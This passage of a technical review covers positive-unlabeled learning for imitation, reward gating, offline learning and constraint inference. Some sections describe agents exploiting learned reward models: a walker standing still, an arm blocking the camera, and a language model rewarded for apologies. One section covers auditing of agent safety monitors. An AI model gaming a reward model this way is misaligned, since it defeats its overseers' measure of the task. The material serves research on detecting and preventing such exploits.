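Whether 2IWIL is wrong here depends on what the scores mean. If $r$ is the probability that a pair came from the good policy, then the good policy chooses the common action 56 percent of the time, and 2IWIL is right to favor it. The objection holds if $r$ is a rating of quality, which people are more likely to give. In the experiments that *PN-GAIL* built from scratch, the scores were rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, which are ratings of quality.

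*PN-GAIL* also improves the classifier that fills in missing scores. With 20 percent of the pairs scored, $b$ is 0.8, so the weight on $\ell_0$ is negative for every scored pair with $r > 0.2$. The classifier then tends to give scored pairs too much confidence and unscored pairs too little. *PN-GAIL* counteracts this with a second pair of canceling terms, for $\ell_1$. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the average error of the predicted confidence fell from 0.213 to 0.056.

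With 20 percent of the pairs scored, PN-GAIL got the highest returns on all six control tasks. On the pendulum swing-up task, with four mediocre demonstrations for every good one, the paper calls PN-GAIL's policy near-optimal and says the other methods failed. However, the average return in the appendix is −466, about 68 percent of the way from a random policy (−1,201) to the optimal one (−117). On Ant, with ten mediocre demonstrations for every good one, the average return was 2,960, compared with 4,272 for the optimal policy. Reducing the scored share to 1 percent, about six pairs out of 600, lowered returns on Ant only slightly. The scores came from the true reward or other precise sources, so human scores may work less well, although PN-GAIL also tolerated random noise in the scores.

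### Which data should be unlabeled

The choice of roles depends on which set someone can vouch for.

| Demonstrations | Other information | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| All good and varied | An approximate $\eta$ | Demonstrations positive, rollouts unlabeled |
| Mixed, and the agent is still poor | None | Rollouts labeled, demonstrations unlabeled (UID) |
| Mixed | Probabilities of coming from the good policy | Weighted demonstrations (2IWIL or IC-GAIL) |
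| Mixed | Ratings of quality | Each demonstration partly positive and partly negative (PN-GAIL) |

UID is attractive when no one can judge the demonstrations, but *PN-GAIL* points out that it relies on the poor demonstrations resembling the agent's behavior. If the agent fails in a different way, its behavior does little to help the discriminator find them. Scoring the demonstrations avoids this problem and can improve the result. On Ant with demonstrations from earlier policies, one of Wu and colleagues' score-based methods had an average return of 1,974, compared with 1,674 for UID.

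None of these methods can handle both mixed-quality demonstrations and a rapidly improving agent without outside information, because neither the demonstrations nor the agent's attempts then have reliable labels. The simplest remedy is to have a person select only the good demonstrations, but this can make the remaining set less representative. If the nut approaches the peg from the left in all three good recordings of the nut task, a discriminator trained only on them may treat a correct approach from the right as a failure.

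## Detecting where a learned reward model can be trusted

Selecting only the good demonstrations discards any useful information in the bad ones. A person could instead rate all the recordings, and a network could learn to predict the ratings. Xu and Denil also apply PU learning to this kind of *reward model*, but there the classifier estimates whether the reward model is reliable at a given state, rather than supplying the reward itself.

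### How an agent exploits a reward model

Regression fits a reward model $r(s)$ by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the ratings. Ratings are expensive, so they usually cover only a small part of the states an agent can reach. Far from the rated states, some predictions are too high, and training on any learned reward pushes the agent toward such errors. A model with a small average error can therefore be badly wrong on the states a trained agent visits.

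Xu and Denil found an exploit in each of their three tasks. The walker held a walking pose without moving. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the banana, but the predicted reward stayed high because the gripper was outside the camera's view. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

People can correct such errors by rating the agent's new behavior throughout training, but this takes repeated work. Xu and Denil use the agent's unrated behavior instead.

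### The gated reward

Their agent receives the reward

$$r'(s) = [D(s) > 0.5]\; r(s),$$

so the classifier $D$ acts as a gate. It lets the predicted reward through where its score exceeds 0.5 and replaces it with zero elsewhere. It trains on the same non-negative loss as nn-PUGAIL, with the rated states in place of the demonstrations. "Positive" now means that the reward model is reliable, so a rated failure is as good an example as a rated success. The replay buffer is again the unlabeled set, and $\eta$ is the share of it on which the reward model is accurate. The reward model is trained separately, while the gate keeps learning as the agent explores.

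In their preprint, Xu and Denil argue that rated states can serve as positives because anyone can check the reward model's training error on those states. They also considered modeling the distribution of rated states and rejecting states that are unlikely under it, but preferred a classifier because modeling the distribution of camera images is much harder than making a yes-or-no decision.

The gate discourages the agent only if $r(s)$ is never negative. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 for every step the banana is on the tray and 0 once it is in the air. An agent that lifts it after 100 steps gets −100. An agent that blocks the camera from the start gets a higher total, 0, because the gate replaces every −1 with 0. Adding 1 to every reward before applying the gate solves the problem. In a 400-step episode, lifting the banana after 100 steps then earns 300, and blocking the camera still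 earns 0. This shift is harmless when all episodes have the same length, as in the arm tasks, but where episodes can end early, it gives the agent a reason to prolong them.

### Which states pass

If $p_R$ is the distribution of rated states, the ideal PU score is $\min(1,\ \eta\,p_R/p_A)$, so the gate opens when $p_A(s) < 2\eta\,p_R(s)$. A gate trained with GAIL's loss, which treats all the agent's states as unreliable, opens when $p_A(s) < p_R(s)$. In this invented example, the reward model is accurate except when the arm blocks the camera, so the correct $\eta$ is 0.9.

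| State | Rated data | Agent | PN score | PU score, $\eta = 0.5$ | PU score, $\eta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana on the tray | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Banana in the air | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Camera blocked | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The PN gate and the PU gate with $\eta = 0.5$ both cancel the reward model's correct reward for a lifted banana, because the agent lifts it more often than the rated recordings show. With the correct prior, the PU gate stays open here. But since $\eta$ can't exceed 1, every ideal PU gate closes on states that the agent visits more than twice as often as they appear in the rated data. A competent agent could easily pass that limit if most of the rated recordings show clumsy attempts. SCAR fails here too, since the rated states are not a random sample of the agent's reliable ones.

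At $\eta = 0.5$, the PU and PN gates open under the same condition. Xu and Denil used this value for walking and lifting, so any advantage of the PU gate on those tasks must come from its behavior with limited data. A PN gate can memorize the rated images and score every new state below 0.5. In GAIL, low scores can still differ and guide the agent a little, but here they all give zero reward.

### Five methods on three tasks

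The ratings in the experiments were the true rewards, between 0 and 1. They came with 50 recordings each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking, made by policies at every stage of training, from random movement to convergence. Xu and Denil compared five methods:

| Method | Reward for a state |
|---|---|
| PRL | Prediction of a single reward model |
| PRL-ensemble | Lowest prediction among several reward models |
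| PNRL | Single model with a PN gate |
| PURL | Single model with an unbiased PU gate |
| nn-PURL | Single model with a non-negative PU gate |

The ensemble's models start from different random weights but learn from the same ratings, so their errors are not independent. If they were independent, and four models each overestimated a state's reward 20 percent of the time, all four would do so together only 0.16 percent of the time.

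All three gated methods did well on the walking task. PRL stopped improving soon after training began. The ensemble did better at first, but then its policy deteriorated. Xu and Denil attribute this to the new states, on which none of the ensemble's models were reliable.

On lifting, nn-PURL performed about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, while the other four methods performed similarly and worse than nn-PURL. PURL and nn-PURL differ only in the non-negative limit, so this result supports the limit more clearly than the imitation experiments did. On stacking, PNRL and nn-PURL improved equally at first, but PNRL then leveled off and declined, while nn-PURL reached optimal performance.

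PRL and PNRL performed about equally on lifting, but for different reasons. PRL predicted rewards that were far too high because nothing limited them away from the rated states, while PNRL's were far too low, as expected if its gate had memorized the rated images. nn-PURL with $\eta = 0.5$ had the smallest reward errors and the best policy. In Xu and Denil's examples of exploits, nn-PURL's reward fell to zero once the walker had stopped, and the method suppressed the reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view.

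nn-PURL also stayed near-optimal on lifting when the distracting blocks had a different shape from those in the rated recordings. The gate must have stayed open for many states that looked slightly unfamiliar. That was the right decision because the blocks' shape doesn't affect the reward, but as in imitation, it depended on the network's inductive bias.

These results are stronger than those for imitation, where nn-PUGAIL's performance eventually declined. They also depend on exact rewards, which are much more informative than demonstrations and less noisy than human ratings would be. As in the imitation experiments, each curve had only five runs and $\eta$ was tuned for each task. For stacking, Xu and Denil also allowed a slack of 0.7.

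### Errors near the rated data

The gate measures how close a state is to the rated data, but a reward model can also be wrong about states close to that data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned in training to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model trained with it apologized persistently, and its training collapsed. A gate like Xu and Denil's might not have prevented this, at least at first, because answers with apologies were probably common in the rated data.

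The opposite error is to reject good behavior that nobody has rated. An agent that discovers a faster grasp gets no reward for it, however accurate the reward model is. The gate therefore favors behavior that resembles the recordings, which is a serious drawback if the goal is to outperform the recorded behavior. Having people rate a sample of the rejected states would help and take less work than rating everything the agent does.

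Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language reward model's reliability depends on closeness to its training data in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They called an answer *supported* if, according to a model of the reward model's training data, every token (a word or part of a word) could follow the text before it. The reward model agreed with a larger reference model on 75.9 percent of supported pairs but only 58.1 percent of unsupported pairs, which is not far above chance. Unsupported answers also became more common as training continued.

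Their method, BSPO, models the distribution of the rated data instead of using PU learning. Xu and Denil had rejected this approach as too hard for images, but it is easier for text because a pretrained language model already predicts the next token. BSPO assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value instead of zero, so it also works with negative rewards. In tests with reward models of three sizes, the reference model's score kept rising under BSPO, while most other methods eventually lowered it. The other methods included ensembles of four reward models, whose members can all overestimate the same unfamiliar answers. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that BSPO assumes the reward model is accurate on familiar answers.

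### Reward models trained on user feedback

No published work seems to use a PU gate of this kind for a language model, but a few recent papers use PU learning to train the reward model itself. The most direct test is ImplicitRM, from *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It uses answers that a user copied as positive examples and leaves the rest unlabeled, since people often like an answer without copying it.

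The SCAR assumption fails here because users often copy factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they like it. ImplicitRM therefore trains two predictors, one for the probability $q$ that the user liked an answer and one for the probability $e$ that the user would copy it if they liked it. For an answer that nobody copied, it combines the two with the formula that Bekker and colleagues used for unlabeled examples.

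Wang and colleagues simulated the copying on three datasets with known ratings. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled answers as negatives | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Unbiased PU | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Non-negative PU | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

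Most of the improvement on the first two datasets came from no longer treating unlabeled answers as negatives, and the non-negative limit added little. On the safety dataset, modeling the differences in copying had a larger effect.

They then used reward models trained on the safety data to train language models. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on HarmBench was 0.84 when the reward model was trained with unlabeled answers as negatives, 0.93 with ImplicitRM, and 0.91 with LaGAM, another PU method. This test did not include the two standard PU estimators, so it doesn't show whether Xu and Denil's loss would make a language model safer.

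The proof that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. The feedback alone can't guarantee this, because the chance of a copy is the product $qe$. An answer with $q = 0.9$ and $e = 0.3$ is copied as often as one with $q = 0.3$ and $e = 0.9$. Swapping the two predictors leaves the likelihood unchanged, so something other than the feedback must determine which is which. The simulation also leaves out the fact that real users copy answers for reasons other than liking them.

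*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the non-negative estimator without a separate reward model. To adapt a language model to one person, it treats that person's writing as positive and other people's writing as unlabeled, because much of what others write would suit the person too. The reward for a text is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the adapted model to its probability under the original. The method replaces the class prior with an estimate of how much the users' preferences overlap. The paper reports consistent improvements over other methods on five writing tasks.

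Methods that learn a reward for a language model from example answers often label data as GAIL does. Both *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) train a discriminator to separate reference answers from the model's own.

### Auditing judges and safety monitors

PU learning can also check an existing evaluator. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that judge which of two answers is better. Like Xu and Denil's gate, the method assesses whether the evaluator is right in a particular case. The positives are comparisons with a human verdict, and the unlabeled set contains comparisons with only the judge's verdict. The method matches part of the unlabeled set to the positives and reverses verdicts that match poorly. Zhang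 and colleagues choose the size of that part by measuring how often the judge agrees with people on a held-out sample, which is a practical way to estimate the class prior.

With Mistral-7B as the judge, agreement with people rose by 8 to 26 percentage points across six types of question. The largest gain was from 37.6 to 63.5 percent, but reversing every verdict would have achieved almost as much, 62.4 percent. With Qwen2.5-7B, a better judge, the changes ranged from −0.7 to +6.9 points. With Llemma-7B, agreement on one type of question fell by 12 points.

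*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to monitors that watch language-model agents for unsafe actions. Between 39 and 58 percent of the alarms in its tests were false. The method ranks alarms so that human reviewers see the likely false ones first, and all the alarms stay in force. The positives are 40 verified-safe recordings per setting that triggered no alarm, and the recordings that triggered alarms are unlabeled. The positives are a severely biased sample of safe recordings, because every safe recording the method has to find did trigger an alarm.

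The standard non-negative estimator failed under this bias, finding an average of 12.7 false alarms among its 27 top-ranked alarms out of 510, about as many as random choice would. The best existing PU method found 17, and Yan and colleagues' method found 22.7. Their method shifts the known positives toward the boundary between accepted and rejected recordings and avoids lowering the scores of alarms that look safe. These two changes account for only about a third of the improvement over their basic PU model. The rest came from combining the rankings of several models and using similarities among the alarms. On a larger set of 4,054 alarms, their method found 94 false alarms in the top 5 percent, compared with 66 for the best existing PU method. But about 4 of its 27 top-ranked alarms in the smaller test were real, so reviewers still have to check each alarm before dismissing it.

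## Learning from logged data of mixed quality

The audit of safety alarms used a fixed set of recordings, as many robot projects must. A laboratory may have thousands of episodes left over from operators, scripts and half-trained policies, but only a few demonstrations of the task it now wants to teach. If new trials are slow or dangerous, it has to train the policy on these data alone, which is called *offline* imitation learning.

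The demonstrations are again the positive examples, and the log replaces the replay buffer as the unlabeled set. Because the log never changes, $\eta$ is a constant, and a person could estimate it once by labeling a random sample of episodes. The agent also can't seek out new states where the classifier is wrong. But the log contains some good behavior, and GAIL's labels train the discriminator to classify all of that behavior as negative.

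The methods below use a classifier to pick out the useful part of the log. Two obvious alternatives are to clone only the demonstrations, which are reliable but too few, and to clone the whole log, including its failures.

### The output as a reward

Żołna was also the first author of the paper that introduced TRAIL. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, turned the classifier's output into a reward. Their method, Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), has four steps:

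1. Split the log in half, and train a reward model $R(s)$ on the demonstrations and one of the halves with the unbiased PU loss. Image augmentation limits memorization.
2. Use $R$ to give a reward to every state in the demonstrations and in the whole log.
3. Train a critic on these rewards to predict the total future reward of each action.
4. Train the policy to copy a recorded action only if the critic rates it above the action the policy would have chosen.

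The split ensures that the reward model has to score some states it was not trained on. Steps 3 and 4 are an existing offline algorithm called critic-regularized regression. It copies only recorded actions, which matters because a critic's predictions are unreliable for actions absent from the data. When the team used D4PG instead, as Xu and Denil had, returns were close to zero.

The main tests used a simulated arm with camera images on four tasks, each with 8,000 episodes. About 25 percent of the episodes were successful, meaning the task was solved for at least half the steps. Each successful episode had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, which gave 161 to 298 demonstrations per task. The table shows average returns, out of a possible 400, for two of the tasks.

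| Training method | Slide | Stack Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning all the data | 103 | 210 |
| Fixed rewards, 1 for demonstrations and 0 for the log | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, PN loss | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward, PN loss with TRAIL's constraint | 224 | 178 |
| Learned reward, PU loss (ORIL) | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The PN reward model used the same augmentation and split, so the PU loss itself added 24 percent on Slide and 11 percent on Stack Banana. Both gains are larger than the variation between the three random seeds. TRAIL's constraint did slightly better than the PU loss on Slide but worse than the PN loss alone on Stack Banana. Fixed rewards, which represent complete memorization as in the TRAIL experiments, did especially badly on Slide.

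These tests favor PU learning because the demonstrations are a random sample of the successful episodes, so SCAR holds by construction, at least for whole episodes. The demonstrations came out of the log, so this is also the one-sample setting. With 25 percent successes and a label frequency of 1/16, the formula for that setting gives $\eta \approx 0.24$, while Żołna and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. The reported numbers don't quite agree, because one sixteenth of 2,000 successes is 125 demonstrations and Stack Banana has 298. That many would imply that about 60 percent of its episodes succeeded, which would also explain why cloning everything worked so well on this task.

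The second set of tests used nine control tasks with 1 to 53 demonstrations. ORIL did better than both kinds of cloning on five tasks, tied on three and lost on one. For four of the tasks, the team then doubled the log with episodes from poor policies, which cut the share of good episodes from 18 to 9 percent, while $\eta$ stayed at 0.5. ORIL's return rose by 10 percent on one task, barely changed on another, and fell by 13 and 27 percent on the other two. The return from cloning all the data fell on all four. ORIL therefore ignored most of the added data even though $\eta$ greatly overestimated the share of good episodes.

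### The output as a weight

ORIL's critic takes a lot of compute to train and can fail when the logged data is poor. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, removed the critic and used the classifier's output to weight each recorded action in behavioral cloning. They call this discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning (DWBC).

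The discriminator takes as input the state $s$, the action $a$ and $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability that the current policy would choose that action. The last input helps when the demonstrations cover only the end of a task and the logged data contain its beginning. The logged states then look very different from the demonstrated ones, even where the logged behavior is expert, but a good policy should still assign high probability to the expert's actions. For a fixed policy, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ depends only on $s$ and $a$, so it gives an ideal discriminator no new information. It is useful as a ready-made feature when data are limited, but it could mislead the discriminator if the policy has already learned bad actions.

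Training alternates between two updates:

1. Every 100 steps, update the discriminator $d$ with the unbiased PU loss, using $\eta = 0.5$.
2. At every step, update the policy by behavioral cloning with the weights

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \alpha - \dfrac{\eta}{d(1-d)} & \text{for demonstrations} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{1-d} & \text{for the log.} \end{cases}$$

The weights come from a worst-case argument. The policy's probabilities are an input to the discriminator, so the policy can change the discriminator's loss. Xu and colleagues train the policy to raise that loss in order to make the discriminator more robust. By the chain rule, the policy's effect on the loss is a product of three factors: how the loss changes with $d$, how $d$ changes with $\log \pi$, and how $\log \pi$ changes with the policy's parameters. They leave out the middle factor, which the argument does not determine, so the formula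 is a theoretically motivated heuristic rather than an exact solution. The first factor gives the terms with $d$ in the formula, and $\alpha$ is the weight of ordinary cloning on the demonstrations.

They set $\alpha = 7.5$ and keep $d$ between 0.1 and 0.9, which leads to these weights:

| $d$ | Demonstration | Logged action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 10.0 |

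A logged action that looks expert gets nine times the weight of one that looks bad. Even the worst action has a weight of 1.1, so the policy still copies bad actions a little. This does limited harm if those actions occur mainly in states that a good policy never reaches.

In the hardest tests with random behavior, the policy had one demonstration, and the log contained nine more expert trajectories among 1,000 random ones. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, DWBC scored 86.7 on a scale where the expert scores 100, compared with 24.2 for cloning the single demonstration. On the two-legged Walker2d, the scores were 90.1 and 45.8. DWBC had the best score, including one tie, on 21 of the 24 tasks that hid expert trajectories in a low-quality log. When the log contained behavior of many skill levels, it had the best score on only 5 of 12 tasks. ORIL often did better on these tasks, perhaps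 because its critic can learn from a range of mediocre and good behavior. Training took 1 hour 44 minutes for DWBC and 8 hours 40 minutes for ORIL.

The comparison did not include DWBC with a PN loss, so it doesn't show how much PU learning contributed. The prior $\eta$ was again too high. In the logs with random behavior, expert steps made up 0.3 to 31 percent of the data, depending on the robot and the number of hidden trajectories. Overestimating $\eta$ matters little for states that only the expert or only the random policy visits, because the ideal PU scores there are still 1 and 0.

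The discriminator can also help choose a policy without running it on the robot. It takes the demonstrations and the probabilities a candidate policy assigns to the expert's actions, and gives higher scores to policies that resemble the expert. In three environments with nine candidates each, these scores ordered almost every pair of policies correctly.

Later methods extended DWBC. *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned model of the robot's dynamics to generate extra rollouts and adds them to the log as unlabeled data. These rollouts come from the policy being trained, so $\eta$ may no longer be constant during training. Sun, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* that discriminators like DWBC's overfit when demonstrations are scarce. They generate artificial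 states and label them with actions from a policy trained on the demonstrations. This gives the discriminator more positives, but the added examples are only as good as that policy.

### Safe negatives first

ORIL and DWBC train their classifier on the whole log. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) introduces TAILO, which first looks for the part of the log that is almost certainly bad. TAILO needs only the expert's states, so the demonstrations can come from a different robot or a video. Most tests used a single demonstration.

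1. Train a first classifier on the demonstrations and the whole log with the non-negative PU loss and $\eta = 0.2$.
2. Average its raw outputs, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ for a score of $c$, over each logged trajectory. The lowest-scoring 80 percent of trajectories become *safe negatives*.
3. Train a second classifier to separate the demonstrations from the safe negatives.
4. Give each logged action a weight based on the second classifier's scores for the current and future states.
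5. Clone the log with these weights.

Step 2 looks for reliable negatives rather than reliable positives. A useful trajectory may contain a long irrelevant stretch that lowers its average score, whereas an irrelevant trajectory is likely to score low throughout. Some methods for learning safety constraints also begin by finding reliable negatives.

With $c_j$ for the second classifier's score $j$ steps later, the weight is

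$$W = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^j \left(\frac{c_j}{1 - c_j}\right)^{1.25},$$

where $\gamma$ is usually 0.998 and the last state repeats forever once the trajectory ends. A state with a score of 0.9 contributes 243 times as much as one with a score of 0.1. The sum gives credit to actions that lead to expert-like states later. An arm that starts in an unusual position and reaches for the banana may not look like the expert yet, but a lift 100 steps later still counts at 82 percent of its full value. ORIL's critic does a similar job, but TAILO calculates the sum directly from the recorded trajectory and has no critic that could diverge.

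Yan and colleagues report that the results were not sensitive to $\eta$. This is plausible because the first classifier only has to rank trajectories, and a wrong prior mostly rescales their scores without changing the order. The 200 expert trajectories in the standard log made up about 17 percent of the steps, close to the assumed 20 percent, but the 40 in a harder version made up only 4 percent.

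On that harder version, TAILO outperformed every other method on the four walking and running robots and roughly matched the best of them on maze navigation and kitchen tasks. It was also the most stable method with up to half of the logged steps deleted. Methods that learn a value function from pairs of successive states often collapsed in that test, and ORIL often diverged in the test with few expert trajectories. These results are learning curves with three seeds each, all from simulation.

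The second classifier usually does not need a PU loss. Ordinary cross-entropy worked better when the demonstrations and the log came from the same kind of robot. The non-negative PU loss worked better when the robots differed, for instance when the expert was a four-legged robot with a crippled leg. In that case, no logged state matches the demonstrations exactly, as in Xu and Denil's test with differently shaped blocks.

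### The output as a filter

The simplest use of a classifier is to keep some trajectories and discard the rest. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, tested such a filter, called PUBC, on recordings from a real three-fingered robot that had to push a cube to a target or lift it and hold it in a given pose. The logs came from a competition and contained data from policies of different skill. The initial positives were the 0.4 percent of episodes with the highest returns, so selecting them required the true reward.

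PUBC makes its own negatives. It pairs a state from one recording with an action from another, or with a random action, because an action taken for a different situation is unlikely to be what the expert would do. It then repeats three steps:

1. Train several classifiers with ordinary cross-entropy to separate the positives from the artificial negatives.
2. Average each classifier's scores over every logged trajectory, and accept the trajectory if most of the averages exceed a threshold. The threshold lies in a dip in the distribution of average scores.
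3. Replace the old positives with the accepted trajectories.

The loop stops when fewer than 2 percent of the trajectories move into or out of the accepted set, and behavioral cloning then trains a policy on that set. Averaging over a trajectory works because a single policy usually produces all of it, so many weak clues can be combined into a reliable decision.

The competition's organizers later revealed which policy had produced each trajectory, so the team could measure the filter's accuracy. The team compared the filter with the two PU estimators, which also used averaging, the adaptive threshold and several classifiers.

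| Data | Unbiased PU | Non-negative PU | PUBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, lifting | 69.4% | 64.8% | 99.2% |
| Real robot, pushing | 88.7% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Average over all 12 datasets | 89.7% | 88.3% | 99.6% |

This is the clearest case in which a PN classifier did better than PU losses. Its negative examples contained hardly any good behavior, whereas the PU estimators had to infer the negative class by subtraction. The cube and its target also started in random places, which gave the estimators many irrelevant differences to memorize.

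But the measure is whether a trajectory came from one particular expert, not whether it was good. Some of the simulated datasets contained a second expert who performed equally well but moved differently, and a correct filter had to reject that expert's trajectories. Rejecting them helps behavioral cloning, which can fail when it averages two styles. For Xu and Denil's purpose, though, every rejected success would be a false negative.

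On the real lifting task, filtering raised the score of behavioral cloning from 0.31 to 0.65, compared with 0.54 for DWBC. On real pushing, cloning the half of the episodes with the highest returns scored 0.85, slightly better than PUBC's 0.83. Over all the datasets, PUBC's total score was 12 percent higher than that of DWBC, which came second.

### How the designs handle mistakes

The methods differ most in what happens when the classifier gives a good logged action a low score.

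| Method | What the classifier scores | Use of the output | Good action with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORIL | States | Reward for a critic | The policy can still copy it if high rewards follow |
| DWBC | Actions in their states | Weight | The policy copies it with a low weight |
| TAILO | States | Weight, summed over the future | The policy copies it strongly if later states score high |
| PUBC | Whole trajectories | Filter | The policy copies it only if the rest of the trajectory scores high |

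A filter such as PUBC is suitable when each trajectory is either good or bad throughout. If a failed episode contains a perfect grasp before the robot drops the cube, PUBC either keeps both the grasp and the drop or discards both. TAILO would give the grasp some credit for the expert-like states that follow it, and DWBC can treat the grasp and the drop separately. ORIL can in principle combine the good parts of several mediocre episodes into a policy better than any of them, but only if its critic is accurate, and the tests on random logs suggest it often isn't.

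### Data for reaching many goals

The non-negative loss has also been useful without demonstrations. In goal-conditioned learning, a single policy has to reach any goal it is given, such as any position of a block. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* pairs each action in a log of trajectories with possible goals. A pair is a positive example if the robot reached the goal later in the same trajectory. Pairs with goals drawn at random from the log are unlabeled, because the robot may or may not be able to reach those goals from where it took the action.

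The classifier's only input is the critic's value for the pair, which reflects how many steps away the goal is. The classifier is trained with $\eta = 0.5$, and the policy trains on each pair with a frequency proportional to $e^C$, where $C$ is the classifier's output. Since $C$ lies between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring pairs appear at most 2.7 times as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Unreachable goals therefore still appear fairly often, but a wrong score does little harm.

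SCAR fails here because the positives never include the most valuable goals, which the robot can reach only by combining parts of two trajectories. Using only the critic's value as input probably helps, because such a goal gets a high score if the critic estimates that it is about as close as goals the robot did reach.

In a task of turning a block in a simulated hand, the sampling method raised one standard algorithm's score from 32.8 to 49.4. Another algorithm was already good at pushing a block, and its score on that task barely improved, from 38.0 to 38.1. When only 10 percent of the log came from experts, the first algorithm's score for pushing rose from 4.6 to 28.3, but its score for turning did not improve. The experiments used ten seeds and compared the method with three other ways to weight the data, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the PU loss.

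The losses printed in this paper and in TAILO's apply the clamp at zero to a quantity with the wrong sign, so implementers should not copy them. As printed, the formula ignores the negative-class term when it is positive and keeps it when it is negative, which is the reverse of the non-negative estimator.

### When an ordinary classifier is enough

An ideal PN classifier is as good as a PU one for weighting logged actions, because GAIL's ideal discriminator still gives the ratio $D/(1 - D) = p_E/p_L$, where $p_L$ is the distribution of the log. Weighting each logged action by this ratio makes the log equivalent to a larger set of demonstrations, as long as the log covers everything the expert does. If the log is 10 percent expert behavior and the rest never overlaps with it, each expert action has $D = 0.91$ and a weight of 10, while every other action has a weight of 0. The false negatives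 lower $D$ from 1 to 0.91 equally for all expert actions. The ideal PU score is this ratio times $\eta$, and multiplying every weight by the same factor does not affect behavioral cloning.

The argument for a PU loss therefore again depends on limited data and memorization. The ORIL ablation shows that a PU loss can help even with augmentation and a split log. But in TAILO's easier setting, with 200 expert trajectories in the log, earlier methods with a plain PN discriminator performed well on all four robots. Cleaner negatives, as in TAILO and PUBC, can make the PU loss unnecessary for the final classifier.

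*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* follows the PN approach for logs that contain errors or deliberately poisoned data. A binary discriminator compares the log with a small set of verified recordings and estimates one density ratio per trajectory. Clipping the ratios keeps a few trajectories from dominating training.

Very unequal amounts of data remain a problem for these classifiers. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) builds on DWBC and related work and finds that the discriminator's decision boundary becomes biased when the log is far larger than the set of demonstrations. It adds a regularization term to the discriminator's loss to correct this, which suggests that the PU loss alone had not solved the problem.

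Even a better classifier would not help with good behavior that the expert never showed. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out that weights based on closeness to the expert are small for all such behavior, so the policy learns mostly from the few demonstrations. Its method instead estimates whether an action is better than what the current policy would do in the same state. A logged action can then get a high weight even in a state far from the demonstrations, for example when it brings a badly placed arm back toward the banana.

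## Learning a safety constraint by moving a classifier's threshold

The classifier's output can serve as a safety constraint as well as a reward, a gate or a weight. The demonstrations then provide examples of allowed states. Examples of forbidden states are usually missing because collecting them would mean breaking the rules on purpose, so the agent's rollouts again serve as the unlabeled set.

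### What an unusually high reward reveals

*Constraint inference* usually assumes that the reward function is known but the forbidden region is unknown. For example, a robot may lose reward for every second it takes to reach a target, while its reward function has no term for the glass on the table. It also assumes that the demonstrations are safe and earn nearly as much reward as the constraint permits.

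Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, inferred that a trajectory must have broken a rule if it costs less than an optimal demonstration of the same task, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. If the demonstrations are only nearly optimal, this comparison needs a margin. For example, if a demonstration costs 110 and may be up to 10 percent above the optimum, only trajectories that cost less than 100 are certain to have broken a rule.

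*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives a cartoon example in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the lower, shorter one. The expert takes the upper bridge. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge and earns more than the expert. Its higher reward is evidence that it violated a constraint somewhere along the route, but the forbidden place could be the bridge or the road leading to it.

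Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and use an integer program to mark each one as safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstration must be safe, and every trajectory that does better on the task objective than the demonstration must contain at least one unsafe cell. Suppose the lower route crosses five cells, two of which the expert also visits. At least one of the other three is then unsafe, but the program needs other trajectories to identify which. The method also requires an exact model of how the robot moves.

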